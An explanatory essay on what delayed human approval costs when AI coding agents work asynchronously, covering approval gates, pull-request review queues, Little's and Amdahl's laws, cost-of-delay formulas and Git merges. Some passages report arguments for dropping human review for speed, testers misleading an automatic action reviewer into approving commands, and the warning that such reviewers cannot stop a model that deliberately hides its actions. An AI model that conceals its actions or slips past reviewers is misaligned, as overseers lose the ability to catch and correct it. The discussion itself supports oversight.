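# What delayed approval costs when AI agents work asynchronously

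## Why agents wait for approval, and what changes when the person does not wait

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task in many steps, with an AI model choosing each step. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, who defines an agent as "a model plus instructions and tools", inside a runtime that can execute tasks for someone. The steps run in a loop. UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* describe this loop for a programming agent. The model picks an action, such as running a project's tests. A surrounding program checks whether its rules allow that action, runs it if they do, and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model uses to decide what to do next. The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools and replies to the person.

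Many agents cannot complete that loop alone because they reach an approval gate, where an action or a piece of finished work cannot go ahead until a person agrees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, places these gates before irreversible actions such as sending emails, deleting files or buying things. Its more general rule is that the agent turns to a person when the estimated chance of success falls below a set threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend on its own.

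Many approval gates for programming agents apply when the agent tries to act outside its sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which it runs. *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's manual for its programming agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must stop and ask. In the usual setup, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands inside its working folder without asking. It needs a person's approval to edit files elsewhere or to run a command that uses the network.

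The other common gate, the pull request, predates AI coding agents. A software project keeps one shared, current version of its code, called the main branch. Developers make changes on separate branches to isolate their work from everyone else's, according to *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* from GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code. When a change is ready, the developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the main branch. The change stays on its own branch until somebody approves and merges it, so reviewers can catch bugs before they reach the main branch, as GitHub's *About pull requests* explains. A project can also make approval compulsory. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* describes rules that keep the merge button disabled until, for example, another collaborator has approved the change and the automated tests have passed.

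Agents now use the same process. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, its background agent gets a temporary environment, makes changes on a branch, runs tests and can open a pull request, all within a session of at most 59 minutes. GitHub contrasts this with assistants inside a code editor, which work through the task together with the developer. Work with a background agent is asynchronous because the person does something else while the agent works or waits.

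### Waiting in mid-task and waiting for review

An agent can wait for a person at two quite different moments, and people who argue about approval delay often think of only one.

An agent can stop mid-task to wait for approval of a single action. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, long did this by default for every file write and every command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant nobody could start a large task and walk away. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, reduces the problem by letting the agent work on other tasks while it waits. The system stores the complete request, notifies the approver and suspends that chain of steps. Approval restarts the chain from the stored point, and a refusal comes back with the approver's reason.

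The agent can also finish the task, open a pull request and wait for review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else has to review it. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a team at Google whose chain of dependent pull requests got stuck behind one reviewer in another time zone. To eliminate 12-hour delays, the team eventually let reviewers approve a change on condition that it passed its tests.

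An agent that stops mid-task to wait for approval has an unfinished job, a context containing everything it has read so far, and often a sandbox with half-edited files, all of which somebody has to keep or rebuild. When a finished pull request is waiting, the agent may have shut down hours ago, leaving a set of changes to a main branch that other people keep altering. The person can judge one command in seconds but has to read a whole change to judge it.

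### Half an hour of work, four hours of delay

Suppose a developer gives an agent a task. The agent works for 30 minutes, then opens a pull request and requests approval. A person approves it four hours later, after a 10-minute review. The approval delay, meaning the time from the agent's request to the person's answer, is four hours, and the whole task takes 4.5 hours. For 3 hours and 50 minutes of that time, neither the agent nor the reviewer is working on the change.

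The developer may also have to wait if a colleague must approve the work and the developer's next step depends on it. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, those 3 hours and 50 minutes of idle time cost about $383, and the review costs about $17.

If the developer does other useful work instead of waiting, the $383 cost disappears. The $17 cost remains because somebody still has to read the change, and people may also lose time switching between tasks. The change still arrives 3 hours and 50 minutes later than it could have.

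Stopping mid-task for approval makes the delay much longer. Suppose that after ten minutes the agent needs permission to download a package, and the developer takes four hours to answer that request too. The agent then does its remaining 20 minutes of work, and the pull request waits another four hours. Half an hour of agent work has taken eight and a half hours, and the developer has had to return to it twice.

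Four hours is a reasonable assumption. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026), drawn from 8.1 million pull requests, rates a team as "good" if a pull request waits one to four hours before review starts, and "fair" at five to 16. Agents' work seems to wait longer than people's. In LinearB's *Engineering benchmarks and research*, the slowest quarter of agent-written pull requests wait at least 17.6 hours for a review to begin, against 3.4 hours for those that developers wrote without AI. LinearB sells tools for measuring such delays, and it stresses that these are only correlations. Agents' pull requests are also larger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 26.

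Public projects seem to show the reverse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median agent pull request merged faster than the median human one in every month of the study. Both findings can be true because the median time to merge leaves out pull requests that never merge. In LinearB's data, 32.7% of AI pull requests merge within 30 days, against 84.4% of manual ones. The public projects also merge more of the agents' changes with no review, so those changes have no approval delay.

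*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of surveyed teams accept response times of minutes or longer and a further 17% set no limit. Only five of the 20 deployments it examined through interviews needed answers in real time. Minutes were acceptable because a person doing the same job would take about ten times as long, but a four-hour approval delay cancels that advantage on any short task.

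### Delay as an argument for removing the person

Approval delay is also one of the main arguments for removing the person from the workflow. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which was formulated in 1967 for parallel computers. Under this law, the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026) applies it to people. If a fraction H of the workflow's time depends on a human, including time at approval gates, the largest possible speed-up is 1/H. In the example, the approval delay takes 240 of 270 minutes, so H is 89%. An infinitely fast agent would cut the total from 4.5 hours to four, a speed-up of 1.125 times. Removing the gate would cut it to 30 minutes, which is nine times as fast. The calculation favors removing the gate, but Mathews does not want it simply removed. He wants each human correction turned into a test or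 a written rule so that nobody has to make it twice.

Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however good the algorithm gets. Firms that keep the overseer lose to firms that do not, and this competition can justify replacing a person with an AI that is worse in other respects.

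Companies have begun to reduce the time agents spend waiting, both for approvals during a task and for review of finished work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that takes over the approvals at the edge of Codex's sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have stopped to wait for a user, but only three did with the automatic reviewer. The paper cites "large productivity costs" as one reason for the change. Anthropic has made a similar automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. For finished work, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports on an OpenAI team that merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. The team made human review optional because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though Lopopolo adds that this would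 be irresponsible for a team producing less. Other teams are reviewing less without having decided to. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI in which pull requests merged with no review rose 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI, which Osmani attributes to reviewers being unable to keep up.

These companies sell agents or tools to manage them, so their claims call for some skepticism, but their case does not rest on speed alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a made-up environment where they had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.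 The result is still evidence against constant small approvals, but it is much weaker evidence against human approval in general, because the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the team's automatic reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

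Asynchronous work addresses the speed argument for removing human approval. The Amdahl's law calculation above attributes 240 minutes to the person, who spent only ten. If the developer does other work in the meantime and other agents keep total output up, a company can keep its approval gates with very little loss of output, and slowness is no longer a good reason to remove the person. Whether people review carefully is a separate question, though the 39% figure suggests that fewer, larger decisions may help there too. This argument fails if waiting turns out to reduce output substantially after all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* already calls human code review a new bottleneck inside the company, where the typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

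The claim in question is that delaying approval does no harm if the person does other things in the meantime and other agents keep working.

Delayed approval can cost money, delay work and introduce errors. The $383 of idle wages was only part of the money. A paused agent may also keep using a paid computer, or need to process its context again when it resumes. The change and everything that depends on it arrive later, and a team can put a price on that if it knows what a day's delay is worth. Errors are the hardest to see because they don't appear on a bill or schedule. In Boonstra's example, a teammate renames something in a shared file, and an agent still working from yesterday's copy writes code that calls a function that no longer exists.

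## The case that parallel agents make approval delay irrelevant

A team can judge approval delay by its effect on latency, the time one task takes from start to finish, or on throughput, the number of tasks the team finishes per hour. In the running example, latency is 4.5 hours, and running more agents doesn't shorten it. People who dismiss the delay accept this, but they argue that a team with plenty of other work should care about throughput, which need not fall.

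When approval is delayed, a developer who runs one task at a time gets one change through every 4.5 hours, compared with one every 40 minutes if the reviewer picked up each change as soon as the agent finished. But each review takes only ten minutes, and the reviewer can spend the rest of the time on other agents' finished work if any is ready.

### Little's law and the 27 tasks

Little's law, a theorem about queues that John Little published in 1961, gives the number of tasks that would fill the gap. Under the law, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. For agents, L is the work in progress, meaning tasks started but not yet approved and finished.

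Little's law holds because each item in the queue is also accumulating waiting time, so average queue length and average wait come from the same total, as Little explained in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). Suppose 27 tasks are open at every moment of a nine-hour stretch. Together they accumulate 243 task-hours. If 54 tasks pass through in that time, they spend an average of 243 / 54 = 4.5 hours in the system. The order in which the reviewer takes the tasks doesn't affect the averages, and the law also applies to any single stage of the process.

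In the running example, a review takes ten minutes, so a reviewer who does nothing else handles six tasks an hour. Agents have to start six tasks an hour to keep the reviewer busy. Each task takes half an hour of agent work and then spends four hours awaiting approval, so there are 6 × 4.5 = 27 tasks in the system at a time. Agents are working on 6 × 0.5 = 3 of them. The other 6 × 4 = 24 are finished and awaiting approval, including the one under review.

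Without the delay, each task would take 40 minutes from start to approval, and only four would be in progress at once, three with agents and one with the reviewer. The reviewer would still approve six an hour, so the delay adds 23 unfinished tasks without reducing hourly output. It also makes the first approval 3 hours and 50 minutes later, which puts the team 23 changes behind, but that gap doesn't grow.

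With fewer tasks in flight, the delay does reduce output. If it stays at four hours, the numbers are:

| Tasks in flight | Changes approved per hour | Share of the reviewer's capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 7 | 1.6 | 26% |
| 14 | 3.1 | 52% |
| 27 | 6 | 100% |

Factory managers use the same law in another form, in which throughput equals work in progress divided by time in the system. As Little notes, a manager who wants more output has to raise the work in progress, shorten the time, or both. A team with slow approvals can therefore answer requests faster or start more tasks. The case for parallel agents is that starting more tasks has become easy. An agent that has opened a pull request can shut down or take another task, so keeping 27 tasks in progress requires only three working agents. If each task took an agent two hours, twelve agents would have to work at once.

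In this calculation, a reviewer who never stops and always takes the oldest of 24 waiting changes reaches a new one after four hours because those 24 are ahead of it. The team could start fewer tasks for a while, shrink the queue and lose no output. The queue is useful only if something else delays review, such as meetings, a time zone difference or a wish to review everything in one sitting.

Suppose the reviewer is busy with other work from 9:00 to 13:00 while three agents finish six tasks an hour. By 13:00 there are 24 finished changes, and the reviewer gets through them by 17:00, approving each about four hours after it was finished. Reviewing every change as it arrived would have led to the same 24 approvals and taken the same four hours of reading, but with an interruption every ten minutes all morning. In this case, the delay seems worth accepting for an uninterrupted morning.

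### How computers hide delay

Computer designers have relied on this method for decades because they found it much easier to move more data than to move it sooner. Patterson (2004) compared four technologies over 20 to 25 years and found that bandwidth, the amount of data moved per second, improved 120 to 2,200 times, while latency improved only four to 20 times.

A processor runs programs as threads, which are sequences of instructions. When a thread needs data from a distant part of memory, it sends a request and stops. The processor records where the thread stopped, switches to one that is ready to run, and returns to the first thread later. The Cray MTA-2, a supercomputer, could hold 128 threads in each processor. It switched threads on every cycle and skipped any that were waiting for memory.

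Little's law gives the number of requests needed to hide the delay. *The Multicore Era* (2025), a post on a University of Texas blog, applies it to a processor from about 2005. Each request to main memory took 60 nanoseconds, and the memory could deliver 6.4 gigabytes per second. Multiplying the two gives 384 bytes, or six of the 64-byte blocks in which the processor fetches data. With six requests always outstanding, the memory is never idle. The processor could keep eight outstanding, so it could hide the delay completely.

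When too few requests are outstanding, the delay on each one limits the overall speed. The same post compares two Intel server processors, from 2010 and 2023. Peak memory bandwidth rose almost tenfold, from 32 to 307 gigabytes per second, but without automatic prefetching, a single core's maximum stayed at about 9.6 gigabytes per second. The newer core could keep 16 requests open instead of ten, but each took 107 nanoseconds instead of 67, so the two changes cancelled out. A developer who buys faster agents but still runs one task at a time is in much the same position.

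Networks are an even closer parallel, because the receiver has to acknowledge what the sender transmits. If the sender waited for each acknowledgement before transmitting again, a long-distance link would be almost empty, so the sender keeps transmitting and holds a copy of everything the receiver has not yet confirmed. Filling a satellite link that carries ten gigabits per second with a half-second round trip requires 625 megabytes in transit at once.

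### Who works this way

Makers of coding agents promote running them in the background, often several at once. Google's *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* describes an agent that works on a cloud machine while its user does something else, then presents its plan, reasoning and changes. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Kathy Korevec, a product director at Google Labs, as saying users could start tasks, close the computer and "come back hours later". OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) predicted that running several agents asynchronously would become "the de facto way engineers produce high-quality code". Truell and Asif's *Meet the new Cursor*, a launch post for a code editor, describes a new era in which "fleets of agents" improve software on their own. According to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), a notice for a conference talk by Cursor engineers,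 agents on a developer's own machine stall at one or two tasks at a time. Cursor's cloud agents, which each get a separate machine, produce more than 30% of the pull requests the company merges internally.

These companies earn more when customers run more agents, so their predictions shouldn't count for much, and their concessions are more useful. OpenAI acknowledged that handing a task to a remote agent takes longer than editing interactively and called manual review of all agent-written code essential. Truell and Asif admit that engineers are still "micromanaging individual agents".

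Independent developers also make this case. The host of coreyja.fm, a programming podcast, calls latency "a feature, not a bug". He thinks an agent that takes between 30 minutes and two hours is better left alone than watched. He also argues that leaving it alone saves money, because vendors charge heavily for fast responses, and someone who has walked away can use a model at normal speed or one that runs on an ordinary home computer. He hands off a task, gets back a plan or a pull request, reviews it, and hands off the next step, which he compares to managing a very fast junior developer.

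Willison's account carries more weight because he began as a skeptic. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (Willison, 2025), he recalls doubting that a second agent could help when he could barely review the output of one. He still reviews and merges only one significant change at a time. What changed his mind was finding tasks that add little to that load:

- research, such as a trial program to see whether two libraries work together, which he doesn't intend to keep
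- questions about how an existing system works
- small maintenance, such as fixing a warning that appears when the tests run
- changes he has already specified in detail, which are much quicker to check because he chose the approach himself

Much of the work on this list avoids approval delay. A research answer, for example, doesn't need to be merged. He also runs some agents without approvals when he is confident that malicious instructions can't reach them, and sends riskier tasks to cloud agents. So his experience is good evidence that parallel agents are useful to a busy reviewer, but weaker evidence that many finished changes can wait for hours without harm.

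A developer who blogs as joshnroy comes closer to the 27-task model. He won't deploy agents' code until he has reviewed and understood it, and he estimates that this limits his speed-up to about 50% when he does tasks one at a time. The only way he sees to exceed that limit without giving up review is to plan many tasks, have agents do them in parallel, then review and merge the results together. He calls this map-reduce, after a method for splitting a large computation across many machines and combining the results. He was only starting to try it when he wrote.

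People who run many agents in parallel soon find that they are the bottleneck. Superset, which makes software for this, describes the problem in *managing coding agents in parallel*. At the time of writing, its staff each managed five to seven agents, with a goal of 100 by the end of 2026. They reported that most of their agents spent more time waiting for review than working. They did not think faster or smarter agents would help, since "it's the humans that don't scale". At ten minutes each, 100 reviews would take one person nearly 17 hours.

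Superset argues that someone running dozens of agents doesn't care how long any one of them takes, so an agent may as well spend longer checking its work before a person sees it. The company suggests running five review agents that each look for a different kind of problem, and another to combine their findings. It also wants agents to prepare a summary and a working preview, so that some approvals need only a click. If the average review fell from ten minutes to five, the reviewer could approve 12 changes an hour and, with the same delay, would need 54 tasks in flight to stay busy.

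Osmani reaches a similar view with fewer agents. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a conductor, who guides one agent in real time, with an orchestrator, who assigns work to several and checks in now and then. He recommends teams of three to five agents, partly because each one adds to the cost, and suggests leaving cloud agents to clear the backlog overnight. He also says the bottleneck has moved from writing code to verifying it. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) reports that his agents made more commits (saved sets of changes) to one of his apps in two weeks than he had in five years, and he now calls himself the bottleneck. One agent assigns work to the others, and for a time a colored mark in a thread's title showed that it needed a decision from him.

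None of this refutes the argument, because the 27-task calculation assumes a fully occupied reviewer, which is also what these developers describe. If review capacity limits output, extra delay reduces output only when it leaves a reviewer with nothing to read.

### What has to be true for the delay to cost nothing

Output stays at six changes an hour only if the tasks are independent, finished work stays usable while it waits for approval, paused work takes few resources to hold, and reviewers keep up.

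The 27 tasks can be in progress together only if none has to wait for another to finish. If one task builds on code from another, and the team wants that code approved before anyone relies on it, the pair takes nine hours however many agents are available. The same limit applies to processors when one memory request depends on the result of the last. The team also has to start a new independent task every ten minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour day, and someone has to think of and describe each one. If the reviewer does that too, at five minutes a task, each change takes 15 minutes of human time and output drops to four an hour. joshnroy names planning time as one of the main limits on working in batches, and Superset expects planning to become a bottleneck on the way to 100 agents.

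The calculation assumes that finished work doesn't go stale, because it treats a change approved after four hours as equal to one approved at once. Code might go stale in a way that data in a network buffer doesn't, since the team in the example merges about two dozen other changes while each one waits. If a quarter of the changes needed repair and a second ten-minute review, the reviewer would still do six reviews an hour, but only 4.8 would be of new changes. The same assumption applies to an agent paused in the middle of a task. Whatever it read before it stopped must still be true, and the action it asked to take must still be the right one.

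The cost of holding work depends on where the agent stopped. A finished pull request is just text changes on a server, and storing 24 of them costs next to nothing. But if every task also stops for a permission that takes four hours, each one spends 8.5 hours in the system, and a reviewer who approves six changes an hour needs 51 tasks in progress to stay busy. Of these, 24 are finished, three are running, and 24 have stopped partway, perhaps with a sandbox still open. If a stopped sandbox cost ten cents an hour, the wait would add 40 cents to each task, which is trivial compared with $17 of review time. At $5 an hour, it would add $20, more than the review.

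Long queues also create extra work, which Little calls queue-related overhead, because a person or program must track every waiting item and find it again. In a load test he describes, a server's response time rose gradually as requests came faster, then rose sharply at about 18 requests a second. He thinks the queue had grown long enough to slow the server.

Finally, work must not arrive faster than people can approve it. If the team started eight tasks an hour, the reviewer would still approve only six, so the backlog would grow by two every hour. In a survey covered in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor sells AI code review. Better tools may help. In *ParallelPilot*, Hosn (2026) found that 16 developers completed 63% more short tasks with a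 dashboard for supervising parallel agents, though they did not feel significantly more in control.

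## The case that waiting stays expensive

Someone can accept the 27-task calculation and still object to the delay. The calculation counts approved changes per hour, but a customer or colleague is usually waiting for one particular change. It also assumes a reviewer who works at full capacity all day without getting careless. Several experienced engineers object on one or both of these grounds and recommend quite different remedies.

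### Ten times slower

In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, gives a rule of thumb that each layer of approval multiplies a process's elapsed time by ten. Almost all the extra time is waiting. By this rule, a bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes five hours once a colleague has to review it. If a team of architects must approve a design first, the fix takes about a week.

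Pennarun gives no data for the rule and says he knows of no theory behind it, but the running example comes close, at nine times slower. He also thinks a faster agent hardly helps, which fits the earlier calculation from Amdahl's law.

Larger projects do little better. Pennarun imagines an agent finishing a week's work in two hours. No reviewer can read all of that at once, so the developer cuts it into pieces, each with its own five-hour review. If there are eight pieces that build on one another, and each must be approved before the next, the reviews would take 40 working hours, as long as the week's work the agent was meant to speed up.

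"You can't overcome latency with brute force," he writes. Running more agents can hide the wait when they are fixing many unrelated bugs, but mostly not when they are building the pieces of one large feature.

Even so, Pennarun doesn't think teams can stop reviewing. He describes developers who have agents repair agents' code until every change causes as many bugs as it fixes. He doesn't want more checks either. He argues that when a factory has two teams of inspectors, each relaxes because the other exists. If each team catches 90% of defects, only one in a hundred gets through. If each catches only 70%, nine in a hundred do, almost as many as with a single inspection that catches 90%. He would replace layers of review with quality built in earlier, so that reviewers never have to make the same kind of comment again.

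### The slow reviewer who gets other work done

Software teams had this argument about code written by people too. Google's public guidance, *Speed of Code Reviews*, gives a reviewer at most one business day to respond. It also addresses the idea that a reviewer's other work makes up for the delay. SwitchDin's adapted version, also titled *Speed of Code Reviews*, says the slow reviewer "gets other work done", but the rest of the team's features and fixes slip by days, weeks or months as each change waits for review and re-review.

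When a reviewer asks for corrections, the corrected version goes back into the queue and waits again, so a change that needs three rounds at four hours each waits 12 hours. This is why Google cares more about how quickly a reviewer responds each time than about how long the whole process takes.

The guidance also warns that slow reviews make developers resent the process and that they pressure reviewers to let weaker changes through. Meta (2022) found that slow reviews correlated with dissatisfied engineers. An agent won't get frustrated, but the person who assigned its task might. The pressure to lower standards seems just as likely when agents write the code, especially for a reviewer with 24 changes waiting.

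But Google wants reviewers who are in the middle of focused work to continue until a natural break, because interrupting them would hurt the team more than a colleague's short wait. By that standard, the reviewer who leaves the morning's changes until 13:00 has done nothing wrong.

### One reviewer for every agent

Osmani (2026) argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that attention is the scarce resource. He compares the developer to a lock that lets only one thread of a program run at a time. Twenty agents can work at once, but whenever one needs a person to judge its work or reconcile it with another's, it has to wait for the developer.

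He also describes a problem missing from the 27-task calculation. A developer returning to an agent has to rebuild their understanding of its task, which takes minutes and never fully works. Under constant pressure, people read less carefully and merge code they don't understand, and this doesn't show up on a dashboard until something breaks.

Osmani would run only as many agents as he can review properly, which he thinks is a low single-digit number for most people. He would also let finished changes pile up a little and review them in one sitting, which makes the first change in each batch wait longer. So he accepts some delay, but objects to starting work that nobody has the attention to judge.

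In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) describes what happens when nobody limits incoming pull requests. OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 open when he wrote. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person 52 eight-hour days. Long before then, he warns, many such changes become too outdated to merge, and their contributors may have lost interest.

Ronacher recommends restricting what comes in. The Pi project automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. Ronacher doubts that machines can take over review entirely, because he thinks a person has to be accountable for the result. He admits he doesn't know how teams will cope if agents keep getting faster.

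### Merging first and correcting later

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI found that many ordinary engineering rules became counterproductive once agents produced far more than people could read. The team keeps few checks that can block a merge and keeps pull requests short-lived. When a test fails unpredictably, the team often lets the change through and deals with the failure in a later run. Agents review one another's work and often merge their own. In Latent Space's interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said most human review now happens after merging, and that the only scarce thing is the team's "synchronous human attention".

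The scale helps explain why. A million lines of code in 1,500 pull requests averages roughly 670 lines per request. *Software Engineering at Google* recommends a limit of 200 for a small change, less than a third of that. At 3.5 pull requests a day, each engineer would have had to read over 2,300 lines.

Correcting mistakes afterwards took time, and for a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code. It then wrote its standards down as rules and set background agents to find and fix violations. People can review most of those fixes in under a minute. The product had only internal users and some outside testers, so a bad merge could hurt relatively few people. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method works elsewhere without similar investment, and he doesn't know how such a codebase will hold up over years.

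### Lighter gates, less intake or faster answers

Pennarun and Lopopolo want lighter review gates, Ronacher and Osmani want less work entering review, and Google and Meta want faster answers from reviewers. A team that complains that "review is too slow" could mean any of these, and each has its own drawbacks.

With lighter gates, some changes no longer wait, but more errors reach the main branch unless something else catches them. Limiting intake shortens the wait for the work that is accepted. The team loses nothing as long as the reviewer always has something to read, but if it limits intake further, it loses the value of the work it turns away. Answering faster keeps every gate in place but interrupts the reviewer more often. Meta, for example, requires review of every change, so it built tools to shorten the wait.

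The right choice depends on the cause of the delay. If a reviewer checks the queue only twice a day, answering faster could cut the wait from hours to minutes. But a reviewer who already reads changes all day has no time to answer faster, so only lighter approval requirements, fewer incoming changes or more reviewers will help.

### What a delay costs

All these arguments fit into one formula for the cost of an approval delay of W hours:

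**Cost of delay = c × W + p(W) × R + V(W)**

- c is the holding cost per hour, such as the price of a sandbox that stays open.
- p(W) is the chance that the work has gone bad by the time approval arrives, because the code, the information or the situation has changed.
- R is the cost of redoing it.
- V(W) is the value lost because the result arrives late.

The formula leaves out the $17 review, which costs the same however long the change waits. It also leaves out the $383 of idle wages, on the assumption that the person has other useful work.

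In the running example, a finished pull request costs almost nothing to hold, so the first term is close to zero. If a quarter of such changes need a second ten-minute review, the second term is about $4, plus the cost of rerunning the agent.

The third term varies far more. Suppose a change closes a security hole in a live system, and there is a 0.1% chance each hour that an attacker will use the hole and do $500,000 of damage. Each hour of delay then costs $500 on average, so a four-hour delay costs $2,000. If the change is instead a routine clean-up that will save the team six minutes of work a day, worth $10, the same four hours are half a working day and cost $5.

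Google's *Emergencies* similarly separates urgent changes from ordinary deadlines. A small change that closes a major security hole is reviewed before everything else, then more thoroughly once the emergency is over. Google considers most deadlines soft and does not regard a week's delay to a release as a disaster. A hard deadline differs from both cases because delay does little harm until the deadline passes and then does a great deal.

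According to Black Swan Farming's *Managing Queues in Product Development*, the cost of a queue is the sum of these costs for everything in it. The order of review therefore matters, even though it doesn't affect the average wait in Little's law. Suppose the security fix joins the queue behind 23 clean-ups. If the reviewer takes it last, it is delayed by about four hours, which costs $2,000. If the reviewer takes it first, it is delayed only by its own ten-minute review, which costs about $83, and each clean-up waits ten minutes longer, which costs about $5 in total.

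Product developers have estimated the cost of lateness this way for decades. Donald Reinertsen, who developed the idea of the cost of delay, found that a six-month delay can cost a third of a product's lifetime profits, as Goljan recounts. Spread evenly over the working hours in six months, that is about 0.13% of those profits for every four hours. But the figure applies only when a delay holds up the whole product, and most single code changes don't. Reinertsen told the consultancy Softhouse that people calculating the cost of delay for the first time are surprised by how large the number is and how quickly they can work it out.

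*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to agents in a formal model. Several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. Each unfinished task adds a penalty, called a "delay weight", in every period, even if its agent is busy with something else. Searching for the answer, interrupting the person and using the person's time to answer each add a further penalty.

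One result supports asynchronous work. An agent with other parts of its task left may be better off asking sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. But agents' questions delay one another, so deciding when each agent should ask without considering the others isn't optimal. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for these delays cut total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The model assumes every answer is correct and doesn't include work going bad while it waits, so it covers lateness better than rework.

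### What approval is worth

Approval delays work, but it also catches errors. Google acknowledges that mandatory review slows new code down. It keeps the rule partly because defects take less time to fix when found early, citing a 1986 IBM study that predates modern automated testing. It values review even more for ensuring that someone besides the author can understand the code. Google also requires review of machine-written changes, though a designated reviewer can approve low-risk ones.

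Agents' code may need this more than most code does. Osmani cites a study of 470 open-source pull requests in which those written with AI had about 1.7 times as many problems as those written by people alone. CodeRabbit, which did the study, sells AI code review.

A gate is worth keeping if it prevents more harm than it costs. Reviewing the routine clean-up costs $26, made up of $17 for reading, $4 for possible rework and $5 for lateness. If review has a 2% chance of stopping a bug that would cost $1,500, it prevents $30 of damage on average, slightly more than the review costs. Reviewing the security fix costs over $2,000 with a four-hour wait but about $100 with an immediate answer, which is a strong reason to answer faster and a much weaker reason to remove the gate.

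*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats where to place approval gates as the same kind of trade-off, using a conceptual model rather than estimates from data. If errors don't spread, the lowest-cost policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, reviewing only some actions can have the lowest cost. In one example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. Delay adds to the cost of each review, so the longer people take to answer, the fewer actions are worth sending to them.

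A long queue can also make approval less effective. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model reviewers who catch more errors the longer they read, though each extra minute helps less and some errors are never caught. Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, review can never reduce this share below 5%, and every ten minutes of reading halves the remaining gap to 5%. Ten minutes of reading then lowers the share to 12.5%, and twenty minutes lowers it to 8.75%. Missed errors later create more work for the same team.

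Every extra minute a reviewer spends on one change also delays everything behind it. With 23 clean-ups waiting, each losing $1.25 for every hour it waits, that delay adds about 48 cents to the $1.67 that a minute of the reviewer's time costs. Bartolucci and Vivo find that a reviewer trying to keep total costs down will therefore let more changes through unchecked as the queue grows, and spend less time on the ones that still look risky.

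## Do code changes become harder to merge while they wait?

The chance that a finished pull request goes bad while it waits, p(W) in the cost formula, depends on what else merges into the main branch. In the running example, two dozen changes merge during a four-hour wait. Most are probably unrelated to the pull request, but a single related one can be enough to make it go bad.

### How Git combines two sets of changes

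Most software projects keep their code in Git, a program that records every version of every file. To merge a branch, Git does a three-way merge, in which it compares the branch's version of each file, the main branch's current version, and their common ancestor, the last version the two had in common.

Suppose an online shop keeps four settings in separate parts of one file. An agent copies the main branch at 9:00 and opens a pull request at 9:30. A colleague merges some changes at 11:00, and somebody approves the agent's work at 13:30.

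| Setting | Common ancestor (9:00) | Main branch (13:30) | Agent's branch | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 20% | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| Shipping fee | $5 | $5 | $4 | $4 |
| Currency | USD | USD | USD | USD |
| Discount | 10% | 15% | 12% | conflict |

When only one side differs from the ancestor, Git keeps that side's change, so the new tax rate comes from the main branch and the new shipping fee from the agent. Both sides changed the discount in different ways, so Git marks the place in the file and stops, and a person or another program has to decide. This is called a textual conflict. Git also reports one when the two sides change neighboring lines.

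Git can resolve the other three rows because it has the common ancestor. With only the two current versions, it could detect that 20% and 21% differ but could not determine which side had made a change.

At 9:30 the agent's change would have merged without a conflict, because nobody had edited the discount on the main branch. While the change waits, the common ancestor remains the 9:00 version, and the main branch differs more from it after almost every merge.

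### Conflicts that Git cannot detect

Textual conflicts are easy to notice because Git reports them. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) describes two deeper kinds of conflict that appear only after Git has combined the files without reporting a problem.

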